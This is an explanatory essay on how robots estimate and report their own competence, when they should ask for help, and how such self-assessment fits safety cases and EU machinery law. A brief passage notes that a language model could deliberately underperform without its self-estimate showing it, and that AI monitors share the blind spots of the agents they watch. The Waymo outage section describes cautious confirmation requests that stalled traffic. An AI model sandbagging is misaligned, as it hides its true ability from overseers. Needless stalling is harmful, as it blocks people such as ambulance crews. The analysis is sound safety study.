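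The arithmetic is simple. If the operator takes over a share f of all tasks, and on those tasks the person succeeds at a rate h and the robot would have succeeded at a rate r, the overall success rate changes by

$$\Delta=f\,(h-r)$$

Suppose the robot correctly flags 20 of 100 deliveries as risky and would complete 8 of those 20 on its own. If the operator steers it remotely through the same crowd, with the same poor camera view, and completes 9, the hospital gains one delivery. If a porter takes the 20 parcels instead and delivers 19, the hospital gains eleven, although the robot's report is equally good in both cases.

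In Conlon and colleagues' grid experiment, debris affected the robot only when it drove itself, so a person who took over after a "bad" report had a built-in advantage, and h was likely to be higher than r. That is a fair model of some robots, but a drone pilot flying through fog on a delayed video link may have no such advantage.

### People who only want to cross the road

Bystanders can't send a porter or take the controls. They usually have a few seconds to decide whether to step out, wait or move aside, and they have had no training in what the robot's numbers mean.

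*Uncertainty on Display* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a self-driving car should show pedestrians how confident it is. In virtual reality, 26 people aged 18 to 34 tried to cross an unmarked street at night as a driverless car approached. In two conditions, a screen on the front of the car showed "Pedestrian Detected" with a confidence level of either 90% or 20%, and the car braked smoothly. In the other two, the car conveyed its confidence only by slowing, speeding up again and then stopping, with sharper changes in speed for low confidence. In all four, it projected a green zebra crossing onto the road once it had stopped.

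Participants felt safer and trusted the car more with the screen than with the hesitant braking, and more at high confidence than at low. Nineteen of the 26 preferred the screen. Even when the screen showed 20% confidence, they judged that car to be more confident than the hesitating one. But only the cars without the screen braked unevenly, so some of the screen's advantage may come from people liking steady braking.

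The larger problem is that the car stopped every time, so people were equally safe whether they waited at 20% or crossed at 90%. The experiment measured how the displays made people feel, but it couldn't measure whether they helped anyone avoid a car that wasn't going to stop. The percentages were also invented for the study.

Four people mistook the number for the battery level, and one at first thought the display was an advertisement. One participant said they would cross at 90% and wait at 20%, but another said that "even 95% or 85% confidence feels insecure". Twelve said the information made them feel safer, and ten said it made them feel less safe. Eight thought pedestrians didn't need it at all, including one who only wanted to know from the car whether it was possible to cross.

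Results for delivery robots are weaker still. According to Luo and colleagues, *Visualizing Confidence in Delivery Robots* (Cumbal and colleagues, 2025) reports two online studies in which showing a robot's confidence made it seem more predictable but had no significant effect on most other measures. Participants disagreed about whether the display was useful. Luo and colleagues suggest that confidence matters more to people when a mistake could hurt them. This may explain the weak results, since people may not worry much about a slow robot carrying a parcel.

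Knowing what a robot will do next may be more useful to a bystander than knowing how competent it is. Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, showed 210 people online short videos of Spot, a four-legged robot, and asked what it would do next. They answered correctly about 14% of the time when the robot gave no signal, 44% when it leaned, crouched or made similar movements, 58% with lights, 82% with speech and 88% with written text. The text said things like "TURNING LEFT", so the 88% largely reflects people's ability to read the answer.

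With no signal, people rated their confidence in their guesses at about 4.7 out of 7, although most of the guesses were wrong. With body movements, they were right three times as often but less confident, at about 4.2. Trust in the robot did not differ significantly between any of the signals. A visitor in a corridor may feel fairly sure where the hospital robot is going and be wrong, and asking visitors whether they trust it wouldn't reveal this.

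### Number, word, movement or explanation?

Nobody seems to have compared all four formats for competence reports in one experiment, so anyone ranking them has to rely on studies that also differ in other ways.

People can check numbers against outcomes, but a bare percentage doesn't show what it measures. Four people read it as a battery level. A hospital could solve this design problem for its operators with a label and ten minutes of training, but it can't train every visitor.

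Words are quicker to read, but they don't show which scores they cover. In the grid experiment, a score of 0.6 on the scale from −1 to 1 counted as "good". The same group's later work on live robots used cut-offs that would make the equivalent score "very good". An operator who had learned the first system would overrate a robot that used the second. The five words may also convey fewer than five levels. When Conlon and colleagues pooled all the reports, the significant differences in control were between "bad" or "very bad" and everything else, so people seem to have read the reports roughly as "take over" or "don't take over".

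Movement is the only format that needs no screen and no shared language. It conveys simple messages about direction better than degrees of confidence. Seven of the 26 pedestrians understood the car's uneven braking as hesitation or uncertainty, while others thought the system had an error or was confused. Deliberately jerky driving could itself be a hazard, and three people called it dangerous.

Explanations only sometimes help people rely on an AI appropriately. *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations could make people accept an AI's recommendations more often without improving results over a confidence estimate alone. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer et al., 2023) found that explanations helped people accept correct advice but not reject incorrect advice. An explanation gives reasons for the AI's answer, and those reasons can be persuasive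 even when the answer is wrong.

The puzzle experiment suggests that a plain description of what the AI did is more useful. Describing the piece it had placed, without mentioning uncertainty, cut the acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points because people could compare the description with what they had asked for. Similarly, an operator or nurse can check a hospital robot's report of "parcel left on the second shelf, ward 4B" more easily than "delivery complete, 92% confidence". This works only if the description is true. The researchers wrote theirs from the record of the actual move, but a robot that mistakes one shelf for another will name the wrong shelf just as clearly.

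### What happens after the first hour

Almost all the evidence above comes from single sessions. The participants on Mechanical Turk had a training round, a few groups of short tasks and a small bonus at stake. These studies can show that people notice a report and act on it while such reports are new to them, but not how an operator responds after thousands of reports, most of them "very good", when something else needs attention.

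Long use could make people either better or worse at using reports. An operator might learn that the robot is overconfident on Monday mornings and discount its numbers then, or might stop reading the reports after too many false alarms. Accurate reports also carry a risk. An operator whose robot has been right for three months may stop looking at the camera feed and miss a failure that the robot also missed. None of the experiments with competence reports ran long enough to observe these effects.

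Interviews with experienced operators suggest how trust develops without such reports. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022) covers 16 search-and-rescue missions adapted from a DARPA contest. Operators said they managed the robots closely at first and gradually learned to leave them alone. They learned this faster when they watched the robots run courses that they had already completed themselves. One said that you "just want to take over because you don't trust them", and another recalled a time when stepping in had done more harm than good.

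Many operators will not get that much practice. Webb and Hunt point out that emergency crews may have to work with unfamiliar robots in teams put together on the spot. They would judge a robot by what they had heard about it, who had supplied it and how it looked. A short competence report might be most useful to these crews, but they would also have the least chance of finding out if it was wrong.

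The hospital could collect its own long-term evidence by recording each report, what the operator decided and how the delivery went. But when the operator decides not to send the robot, a porter takes the parcel, so nobody knows whether the robot would have arrived. Without that information, the hospital can't work out D or tell which refusals were justified. To find out, it would sometimes have to send the robot on a harmless errand that the robot had rated "bad", with someone walking behind it.

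## What should a robot do when it judges that it may fail?

Suppose the hospital robot reaches the lobby, finds it crowded and lowers its estimate of success. It could carry on, slow down, stop, ask the operator a question or hand over the steering. The best choice depends on the estimate and on the drawbacks of each option.

### The price of asking and the price of failing

In the simplest case, the robot either acts alone or gets help that always works. Let p be the probability that it succeeds alone, c_F the cost of a failure and c_H the cost of help. Acting alone costs (1 − p)c_F on average, and asking costs c_H, so acting alone is cheaper only if

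$$(1-p)\,c_F<c_H\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p>1-\frac{c_H}{c_F}$$

If asking for help takes two minutes of staff time and a failed delivery takes 200, the robot should act alone only when its chance of success is above 99%.

With such a high threshold, overconfidence near the top of the scale does the most harm. If the robot reports just over 99% and acts alone, the average loss appears to be two minutes. If it completes only 79% of such runs, the average loss is 0.21 × 200 = 42 minutes. A robot that reports 60% when the truth is 40% would ask for help either way, so that error loses no time. The expected calibration error can fail to reflect this difference. If only 5% of runs get a report above 99%, a 20-point gap on those runs adds only 0.01 to the total.

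The person who helps can also fail. If they succeed with probability h, the expected loss from asking is c_H + (1 − h)c_F, so the robot should ask when its own probability of success is below h − c_H/c_F. With a remote operator who succeeds 90% of the time, this threshold drops from 99% to 89%.

The same arithmetic covers the other options. Slowing down might add a minute and halve a 4% chance of failure. Because slow collisions do less damage, it might also reduce the loss per failure from 200 minutes to 50. The average loss would then be 1 + 0.02 × 50 = 2 minutes, compared with 8 for carrying on at full speed. To make this comparison, the robot needs an estimate for each option, not just a single 96% chance of success for the delivery.

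If the hospital counts only staff time as a cost, the robot will take too many risks with the patient on crutches.

### Learning how much autonomy people will allow

A hospital can't write down in advance how likely each outcome is, and how bad it would be, for every door and corridor. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that learns from people's reactions how much autonomy to use in each situation. When it plans, the robot chooses each action together with one of four levels of autonomy.

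The robot predicts how people will respond at each level. When it must ask for approval, for example, its chance of reaching a new state s′ by taking action a in state s is

$$P(s'\mid s,a)=\lambda_{\text{yes}}\,T(s'\mid s,a)+\lambda_{\text{no}}\,\mathbf{1}[s'=s]$$

Here λ is the learned probability of each answer, and T is the robot's own model of what the action does. If staff approve 80% of requests to open a door, and the robot succeeds in opening it 90% of the time once approved, it gets through on 72% of attempts. The robot may do better to have someone open the door or to take another route.

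For each situation, the robot looks for the level of autonomy with the lowest expected total cost, including the person's time. Basich and colleagues call this level the system's competence. Unlike Israelsen and colleagues, they use the term to describe the robot and its supervisor together. The designers initially limit which levels the robot may use, with stricter limits where failure would have serious consequences. The robot must get a person's permission before it tries a level outside those limits. Basich and colleagues call this rule *gated exploration*.

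They tested this on a simulated campus delivery robot that had to cross roads and open doors. A door's color showed whether the robot could open it, but the meaning of each color changed from building to building. The table shows how the share of actions at each level changed over repeated runs of one delivery.

| Level of autonomy | What the person does | First run | Run 25 | Run 100 | Run 150 |
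|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Carries out the action | 12.5% | 25.0% | 18.2% | 12.5% |
| Verified | Approves or refuses beforehand | 45.8% | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Supervised | Watches and can override | 0% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Unsupervised | Nothing | 41.7% | 12.5% | 81.8% | 87.5% |

By run 150, the robot chose the most efficient level in nearly every situation it could still encounter on that delivery. The supervisor had responded about 275 times by then, mostly in the early runs. When destinations were random, the robot needed about 375 responses over 450 runs to reach a similar result across the whole campus.

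The robot learns what people permit, which may differ from what it can do. Basich and colleagues acknowledge that a supervisor with a poor understanding of the robot will hold it back. The opposite error seems more dangerous. If a busy supervisor doesn't notice the robot crossing a road badly, the robot takes the lack of an override as a sign that it can cross that road safely. The theory assumes that people answer consistently apart from rare mistakes. Both test environments were simulated.

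A supervisor's consistent answers can also look random to the robot. For example, if it can open only push doors but can't tell them from pull doors, it will find no pattern in the approvals and refusals and will settle for little autonomy. *Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022) adds a method that divides such situations more finely until the answers show a pattern. The paper also describes an advantage of a robot that obeys limits without knowing the reasons for them. A supervisor can forbid it to use an icy pavement alone, even if its sensors can't detect black ice and a self-assessment based on them would miss the risk.

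### KnowNo: asking when several actions remain plausible

Sometimes the robot can do the task but doesn't know which task the person meant. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, use the example of a kitchen robot told to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. Their system, KnowNo, works in four steps:

1. A language model reads the instruction and a description of the scene, and writes four possible next actions, labeled A to D. The system adds option E, "an option not listed here".
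2. The model answers its own multiple-choice question, which gives each letter a probability.
3. The system keeps every option whose probability is above a threshold.
4. If one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks the person to choose among those that remain.

KnowNo sets the threshold by conformal prediction, the ranking method that failure detectors use for their alarms. The threshold limits how often KnowNo leaves out the correct option. Ren and colleagues labeled the correct action in 400 example scenarios, which took between 1.5 and 4 hours. For tasks with several steps, they used the lowest probability that the model gave to a correct action at any step, so the limit applies to the whole task.

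Suppose a nurse tells the hospital robot to leave a parcel "at the desk", and the threshold is 0.25. If the model gives 0.55 to the reception desk and 0.38 to the pharmacy desk, both pass the threshold, so the robot asks which one. If it gives them 0.90 and 0.06, only reception passes, and the robot goes there. Unlike a plain confidence score, the method also identifies which options to ask about.

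Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on real robots with deliberately ambiguous instructions. They compared it with a simpler rule that adds options until the model's uncorrected probabilities reach a set total. They adjusted that total so that both methods would choose the right action about equally often.

| Task and method | Target | Chose the right actions | Completed the task | Trials in which the robot asked |
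|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen, simpler rule | – | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen, never asks | – | 62% | 51% | 0% |
| Sorting toy food, KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Sorting toy food, simpler rule | – | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| Sorting toy food, never asks | – | 41% | 38% | 0% |

KnowNo chose the right actions about as often as guaranteed, while asking fewer questions than the simpler rule. But in the kitchen, it completed 76% of tasks against a target of 85%, because the robot sometimes chose the right action but failed to carry it out. The guarantee assumes that the robot always carries out the action it chooses and that people always answer correctly.

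A robot with a weaker language model can still meet the target success rate, but it has to ask for help more often. When Ren and colleagues replaced their model with GPT-3.5 in a planning-only test of the kitchen tasks, the rate of help requests rose from 67% to 86%. A hospital that compared two robots only by their guaranteed success rates could miss a large difference in the operator's workload.

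### When answering a question isn't enough

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops the assumption that the robot can carry out whatever it chooses. The robot arm draws ten movement plans from its controller, and a world model predicts the result of each. A language model describes the predicted results in words and judges which ones fit the instruction, with "none of the above" as an extra option. If one plan is left, the robot carries it out, and if several options are left, it asks a question. If only "none of the above" is left, it asks the person to guide the arm by remote control, and later learns from the correction.

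The language model tended to be overconfident. When the instruction was to put a block in the hole on the user's "dominant-hand side" and all ten plans used the right-hand hole, it did not consider that the user might be left-handed. When prompted to reason step by step, it asked questions almost every time. It did better when it first listed what the user might mean and then judged the plans against each meaning.

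On ambiguous instructions, the system succeeded about 15 percentage points more often than a similar one that never asked, but with 20 trials per condition, that is a difference of only three runs. People had to intervene in 5% to 6% of steps, compared with 6% to 20% when a person watched and stepped in at will, and 16% to 27% when disagreement between several copies of the controller triggered the request. Each question counts as one step, however long the person takes to answer. The guarantee also depends on accurate descriptions of the results, so an error in the world model can still lead the robot to carry out a bad plan.

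In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026) use failure rates on whole tasks to decide when a robot should ask for help. A small network predicts how far the robot's next movement will be from an expert's, and the robot asks for help when that difference exceeds a cutoff. To choose the cutoff, they run a set of test tasks with each candidate value and count the failures. A cutoff passes if a robot failing at the highest acceptable rate would be very unlikely to fail so few times. Of the cutoffs that pass, they use the one that produces the fewest requests for help. The predicted difference doesn't have to be a calibrated probability, because cutoffs are judged only by how the robot performs when using them.

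In simulation, this method met the target success rate in 11 of 12 combinations of model and task group. But with π0-FAST, the robot asked for help at 49% of its decision points on average, and its success rate rose only from 63% to 72%. Asking equally often at random moments raised it to 66%, so most of the gain came from choosing the moments well. The "expert" was another trained network that supplied the next movements on demand. No operator could do that at half of all decision points, so the results are weak evidence of how the method would work with people.

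*INSIGHT* (2025), an earlier method for triggering help requests in VLA models, tracked the uncertainty in action probabilities over time. It was most reliable when its training data had detailed labels, which take a lot of work to produce.

### The person on the other end

The decision rule assigns a fixed penalty to asking for help, but the right penalty depends on what the operator is doing and whether they can help at all. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained an alert system on 134 simulated missions to predict how much progress a robot would make alone and how much it would make after a person stepped in. The system tends to send an alert when the first prediction is low and the second is high.

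Twenty people, mostly novices, then supervised a real four-legged Spot robot as it explored an outdoor area. At the same time, they had to check the objects it had detected. Each person did three ten-minute sessions: one without alerts, one with a fixed rule that sent an alert when the robot stopped moving or covering new ground, and one with the learned system.

| | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned alerts |
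|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by useful help | – | 47% | 63% |
| Reported workload (0–100) | 52 | 44 | 39 |
| Trust score | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

The learned alerts led to more exploration with less work, but the differences in trust were not statistically significant. Participants found it hard to divide their attention and said alerts helped most when they were busy with the other task. More than a third of the learned alerts produced no useful help.

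The robot was exploring effectively again an average of 11 to 14 seconds after an alert. That delay is harmless when the robot is stopped in front of a rock. But a car at 50 km/h travels about 70 meters in the five seconds a driver might need just to look up and understand the road. A vehicle that hands over control while moving therefore has to predict trouble well in advance or be able to cope alone until the person is ready.

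*Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* suggests that a robot should also report when a task has become easier, so that the operator can hand control back to the robot.

### Many robots, one queue

Suppose one operator looks after forty hospital robots, each of which asks for help once an hour, and a request takes a minute to resolve. The operator is busy for 40 minutes of every hour. If requests arrive at random and vary in length, a standard formula for queues gives the average wait as

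$$W=\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\,s$$

where ρ is the share of time that the operator is busy and s is the average time per request. With ρ = 2/3 and s = 1 minute, a robot waits two minutes on average. If each robot starts asking twice an hour, 80 minutes of work arrive every hour, and the backlog keeps growing.

Waiting also adds to the cost of help. If a ten-minute wait raises that cost from 2 to 12, the threshold for acting alone drops from 99% to 94%. The robots are no more competent than before, so the hospital has to accept more failures or find more operators. The formula also assumes that robots need help at unrelated times, but a fire alarm or a broken lift can make all forty ask at once.

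On December 20, 2025, a power cut disabled traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco, where Waymo operates driverless taxis. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop but sometimes request a "confirmation check" first. According to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), staff called "fleet response" agents answer the cars' questions. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, but requests came in faster than staff could handle them. Waymo acknowledges that the delays added to congestion.

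SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that more than 1,500 of the taxis stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes, and that people had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. At a city hearing, Waymo's representatives would not disclose how many remote operators it had for its fleet.

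It isn't clear how many cars stalled because they were waiting for an answer. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks, which could have cut cars off from remote staff. Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society says some of the taxis were blocking each other. Clearing such a jam may require moving certain cars first, which is difficult if remote staff handle each car separately.

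Fortune (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, who called the event an "operational management failure" and saw no sign of a software failure in the cars. The decision rule supports that view. Asking for confirmation at an unusual intersection is sensible when an answer takes seconds, but it became harmful when hundreds of cars did it at once. Waymo says it introduced these checks out of caution when its service was new, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts.

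Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. This deals with the shared cause for the whole fleet, but it would not help with an emergency that nobody has prepared for. A fleet therefore also needs a limit on how many cars can wait for help at once, and a safe place for them to wait.

### When stopping is the dangerous choice

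Stopping can put people at risk, although engineers often treat it as the safe option and it usually is for a slow robot in an empty corridor. A stalled driverless taxi can hold up an ambulance. A robot arm may drop what it is holding if it loses power, or trap someone's hand if it freezes. A two-legged humanoid needs its motors to keep its balance, so cutting the power makes it fall, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect.

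Stopping too readily can also make a robot useless, as happened with the simulated moon vehicle that kept backing away from unfamiliar images. Pagliarani and colleagues write that constant halting can likewise make it impossible for robots and people to work together.

For physical contact, they propose that a robot predict a safety margin for each action:

$$\text{margin}=1-\frac{F}{F_{\max}}$$

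Here F is the contact force and F_max is the highest force allowed for that person and situation. Because predictions are uncertain, the robot uses a cautious lower estimate of the margin. The true margin should fall below this estimate in no more than a small, chosen share of tests. The robot may take an action only if the estimate is above zero. If no action qualifies, it switches to a fallback its designers defined in advance. They want the fallback to be simple and easy to recognize, because a person who sees a robot hesitate can't tell whether it is giving way, planning a new route or failing.

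A safe fallback is a separate competence, with its own standard and chance of failure. For a hospital delivery robot, the standard might be to stop clear of doorways, keep hold of the parcel and show people that it is waiting. Normal deliveries provide little evidence of whether the robot can do this, because it seldom needs to. The hospital would have to stage situations that trigger the fallback and, by the rule of three, run 300 trials without a failure to support a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence.

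The fallback also has to work when other parts of the robot don't. Moving to the side of a corridor requires a working camera, so a robot that judges its camera unreliable needs a second fallback, such as braking gently where it is.

In some places, no good fallback exists. Basich and colleagues simulated a car that had to pass an obstacle by driving into the oncoming lane. Once there, it could not safely stop to wait for an answer, and another car could fill the space behind it. They therefore required the car either to get approval before it pulled out or to let a person drive. In the oncoming lane, it could continue only if a person was ready to take over. Likewise, the hospital robot should ask before it enters the lift, because nobody else can use the lift while it waits in the doorway.

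## How much can self-assessment contribute to the case for deployment near people?

The hospital must decide whether its delivery robot may share the corridors with patients and visitors at all. The robot's estimates of its own competence could be part of the evidence, but researchers disagree about which evidence should count most.

### Self-assessment, outside measurement or softer failures

Israelsen and colleagues ask whether people who aren't roboticists can judge a machine responsibly, without "blind trust". They argue that researchers working on explaining AI decisions often assume the system can do the job, and so don't ask whether anyone should assign the job to it. Their answer comes from older branches of engineering. A bridge designer estimates how uncertain the loads are and builds in a margin. An autonomous system could report its own margin for each task, and users could read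 it without knowing how the software works.

This claim does not extend to certification. Israelsen and colleagues leave the relation between their scores and formal methods of certifying a system to future work. DARPA's CAML program similarly aimed more to give operators insight and alerts than to certify learning systems, according to Avionics International's *Understanding Competencies of Machine Learning Systems and Building Human-AI Trust*.

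Rabanser and colleagues suggest that people might judge a software agent better from reliability figures measured over many runs than from the agent's own statements of confidence. They pose this as a research question and haven't tested it on users. Their own measurements give mixed evidence. Recent models' stated confidence matched their actual success rate noticeably better than older models' did. But on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks, recent models were no better than older ones at giving lower confidence to the tasks they failed, and some were worse.

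They also argue that the required reliability should rise with autonomy. A system that succeeds on 90% of tasks can be useful if a person checks its output but unacceptable if it acts alone. A robot in a corridor mostly acts alone, even with an operator watching, because the operator's stop command may arrive after the robot has hit someone.

A third approach, which doesn't require the robot to predict its own failures, is to make those failures less harmful. Pagliarani and colleagues point out that smooth shapes, light moving parts and soft materials can reduce the severity of an impact when collision avoidance fails. Lower speed also helps, because a moving robot's kinetic energy is ½mv². A 60 kg robot has about 68 joules at 1.5 m/s and 17 joules at half that speed.

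However, Pagliarani and colleagues warn that a soft robot that looks gentle can still do harm if it moves fast, has heavy parts or stores energy like a spring. Force limits also depend on the person, so contact near a premature baby's head, for instance, would need its own evidence. Pagliarani and colleagues want designers to evaluate physical protection together with predictable behavior and accurate expectations, and don't rank it above either.

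The hospital could use all three approaches, but it has to choose between them when a manufacturer offers one to make up for a weakness in another, for example by fitting a good failure detector to a robot that is too fast and heavy for the corridor.

### Shared blind spots

Suppose the robot makes 10,000 deliveries and fails on 500. On 490 of these, it gets stuck, arrives late or leaves the parcel in the wrong place. On the other 10, it drives into someone. A detector that catches 450 of the 500 failures has a catch rate of 90%, but that figure fits very different results:

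| Detector | Minor failures caught (of 490) | Collisions caught (of 10) | All failures caught | Collisions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 441 | 9 | 90% | 1 |
| B | 448 | 2 | 90% | 8 |
| C | 450 | 0 | 90% | 10 |

Detector C prevents no collisions at all, and its data sheet could show the same 90% as detector A's.

Something like detector B is quite plausible. A stuck robot stands still or repeats the same movement, which is easy to notice. When a robot hits someone, it is often because its software didn't detect the person, and then the run looks normal until contact. If the self-assessment uses the same camera and image software, it may miss the person too.

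Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure. Let β be the share of dangerous failures whose cause also blinds the detector, and let m be the share that the detector misses among the rest. Then

$$P(\text{missed}\mid\text{dangerous failure})=\beta+(1-\beta)\,m$$

The table shows what this means for the 10 collisions, if half of them have a cause that also blinds the detector:

| Protection | Collisions that still happen in 10,000 deliveries |
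|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| Detector with no shared blind spots, m = 10% | 1 |
| Detector with β = 50%, m = 10% | 5.5 |
| Better detector with β = 50%, m = 1% | 5.05 |
| The β = 50%, m = 10% detector plus a separate sensor that misses 10% of the remaining cases | 0.55 |

Adding a separate sensor prevents about five collisions, while making the detector ten times better at catching the kinds of failure it can detect prevents less than half of one. The calculation assumes that the new sensor's misses are unrelated to the detector's, so a second camera exposed to the same glare would help much less.

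The 50% is invented, and a realistic value would be hard to find because tests of failure detectors mostly count failed tasks. They don't measure how many dangerous failures share a cause with the detector's own errors.

BAE Systems' MindfuL software, a product of the CAML program, runs separately from the system it monitors. It compares the current scene with stored experiences and alerts the operator when the scene is unfamiliar. Julia Filiberti, a scientist at BAE, told Avionics International that it might also identify a failing sensor, because degraded images would look unfamiliar. But during a mission MindfuL uses the same sensor data as the system it monitors, so both would miss a glass door that the camera can't detect.

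Asking a second AI model to check the first has a similar weakness. Rabanser and colleagues note that such a monitor inherits the limitations of the agent it supervises, so it may need a monitor of its own. Monitors with simple fixed rules can offer firmer guarantees, but they miss many new kinds of failure.

Self-assessment also assumes that the system is doing the task as well as it can. A language model could in principle perform below its ability, and its own estimate might not reveal this. This is a reason to give less weight to a percentage that a language model writes than to one that a program computes from recorded runs.

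### When a successful delivery hurts someone

A delivery that takes eight minutes and knocks away a patient's crutch is a success under the hospital's ten-minute standard. If nobody changes the label, a failure detector trained on the hospital's records will learn to give that run a low risk score. It could then give its lowest risk scores when the robot hurries past people.

The robot therefore needs two estimates, one for the chance that the parcel arrives on time and one for the chance that someone gets hurt. A single combined number would let punctual deliveries make up for injuries. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score for this reason, since an average can hide rare catastrophes. They calculate a separate safety score:

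$$\text{safety}=1-P(\text{violation})\times\text{average severity of violations}$$

Severity ranges from 0.25 (low) to 1 (high). Even this score can be the same for robots that pose different risks to a bystander. A robot with a low-severity incident on 4% of runs scores 0.99, and so does a robot with a high-severity incident on 1% of runs. The hospital would therefore need a separate limit for serious injuries.

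An average over all bystanders can be misleading too. Suppose 2% of the people in the corridor use a walking frame, and the robot detects 95% of them and 99.9% of everyone else. It detects 99.8% of people overall, but about half of the people it misses use a walking frame, and they are also the least able to jump aside.

Pagliarani and colleagues describe how a standard might take this into account, using the example of a robot that hands a cup of water to an elderly patient. The designers list patients, visitors and staff separately and set limits for each group based on how close its members come, what contact is acceptable and how well they can react. When the robot can't tell which group someone belongs to, it uses cautious limits. The designers then test whether the robot stays within these limits as often as it predicts. This is an illustration, not an experiment, but the same steps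 would suit a corridor.

### A monitored claim in a safety case

A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. It divides a broad claim, such as "the robot is safe enough for the fourth-floor corridor", into smaller ones that people can test. One of these can be about the robot's self-assessment, but it has to state which dangers the self-assessment covers and how often it catches them.

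Suppose the hospital accepts one injury in 100,000 deliveries. Without protection, the robot would head into someone 100 times in that many deliveries. A separate laser scanner stops it in 95 of those cases, leaving 5 contacts. Because the robot is slow and padded, only one contact in five causes an injury. That leaves one injury, so the robot meets the limit without relying on self-assessment.

Suppose tests show that self-assessment stops 45% of the dangerous approaches before the scanner has to act, the rate that follows from β = 50% and m = 10%. The expected number of injuries drops from 1 to 0.55, which gives the hospital some margin in case the scanner works less well than promised. If the manufacturer removed the scanner and relied on self-assessment alone, 55 contacts and 11 injuries would remain.

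Self-assessment has to be tested in dangerous situations, which nobody would arrange with patients, but the manufacturer could use dummies. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that self-assessment stops at least 90% of dangerous approaches takes 29 staged approaches without a miss, and showing that it stops at least 99% takes 299. The tests also have to include glare, glass and people on the floor, because a clearly visible dummy would never reveal a blind spot shared by the system and its self-assessment. A false-alarm limit from conformal prediction can't replace these tests, since it doesn't limit missed failures.

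The scanner would also help the hospital check the claim in daily use. At first, the self-assessment could run silently, without stopping the robot. Each time the scanner stopped the robot, a log would show whether the self-assessment had already given a warning. At 200 deliveries a day, this would produce about 17 cases in three months. If the true rate were 45%, the chance of two or fewer warnings among the 17 would be less than 1%, so a result that low would be good grounds for dropping the claim. However, the log would include only dangers that the scanner detected, and a scanner that sweeps the floor at ankle height could miss an arm hanging over the side of a bed.

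False stops need a limit as well, or staff may start to override the robot.

The evidence also goes out of date. Rabanser and colleagues write that even a minor change to an AI agent's instructions can alter its behavior. They suggest that organizations assess the effect on reliability before each update, much as the aviation and car industries review their safety cases. The hospital would then treat the self-assessment claim as unproven after every software update until the robot passed the staged tests again. Rabanser and colleagues also warn that people who treat good reliability scores as sufficient could use them to justify deploying a system too early.

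### What European law requires

The European Union's Machinery Regulation will replace a 2006 directive on January 20, 2027. It requires manufacturers to first design hazards out or reduce the risks, then add protective measures for the remaining risks, and only then inform users about any risks that are left. A competence report on the operator's screen is closest to the third step, so a manufacturer probably could not offer one in place of a safer design.

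The Regulation explicitly protects bystanders, since its term "exposed person" covers anyone in the danger zone, whether or not they use the machine. An autonomous mobile machine must work in an enclosed zone, carry devices that detect people and obstacles, or both. Its control system must perform the safety functions itself, even when a remote supervisor is giving orders. The hospital therefore couldn't count on the operator to prevent collisions.

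Machines with "self-evolving behaviour" must stay within a defined task and movement space. Their safety software must also record data about its decisions, and the Regulation requires this data to be kept for a year. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in ways that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. The robot that Basich and colleagues designed, which gains autonomy as people approve its actions, could probably still learn which doors to open, but it could not relax its own safety limits.

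The rules on supervision come closest to requiring self-assessment. Where a supervisory function is relevant, the machine must alert its supervisor to unforeseen or dangerous situations, including impending ones. A failure detector could provide some of these alerts, but so could a simple sensor, and the requirement doesn't mention an estimate of competence. The supervisory function may only stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position, so the hospital's operator would seem to need a separate remote-control mode to steer the robot through a crowd. The machine must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is off.

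Where relevant, these learning machines must also communicate to their operators what they are going to do and why. The Regulation doesn't require them to do this for visitors in the corridor, although they must respond to people appropriately.

A manufacturer that presents self-assessment as a safety measure may face more scrutiny. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists six categories for which an outside body must assess conformity. One is safety components with self-evolving behavior that use machine learning. A learned detector that stops the robot to protect people might belong in this category, but Cristal Standards' *Distribution Warehouse With Automated Guided Vehicles And Robots Working On Conveyor Belt* (2025) notes that the Regulation gives no technical definition of "self-evolving behaviour". It is unclear, for example, whether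 the category includes a network that stops learning before it leaves the factory.

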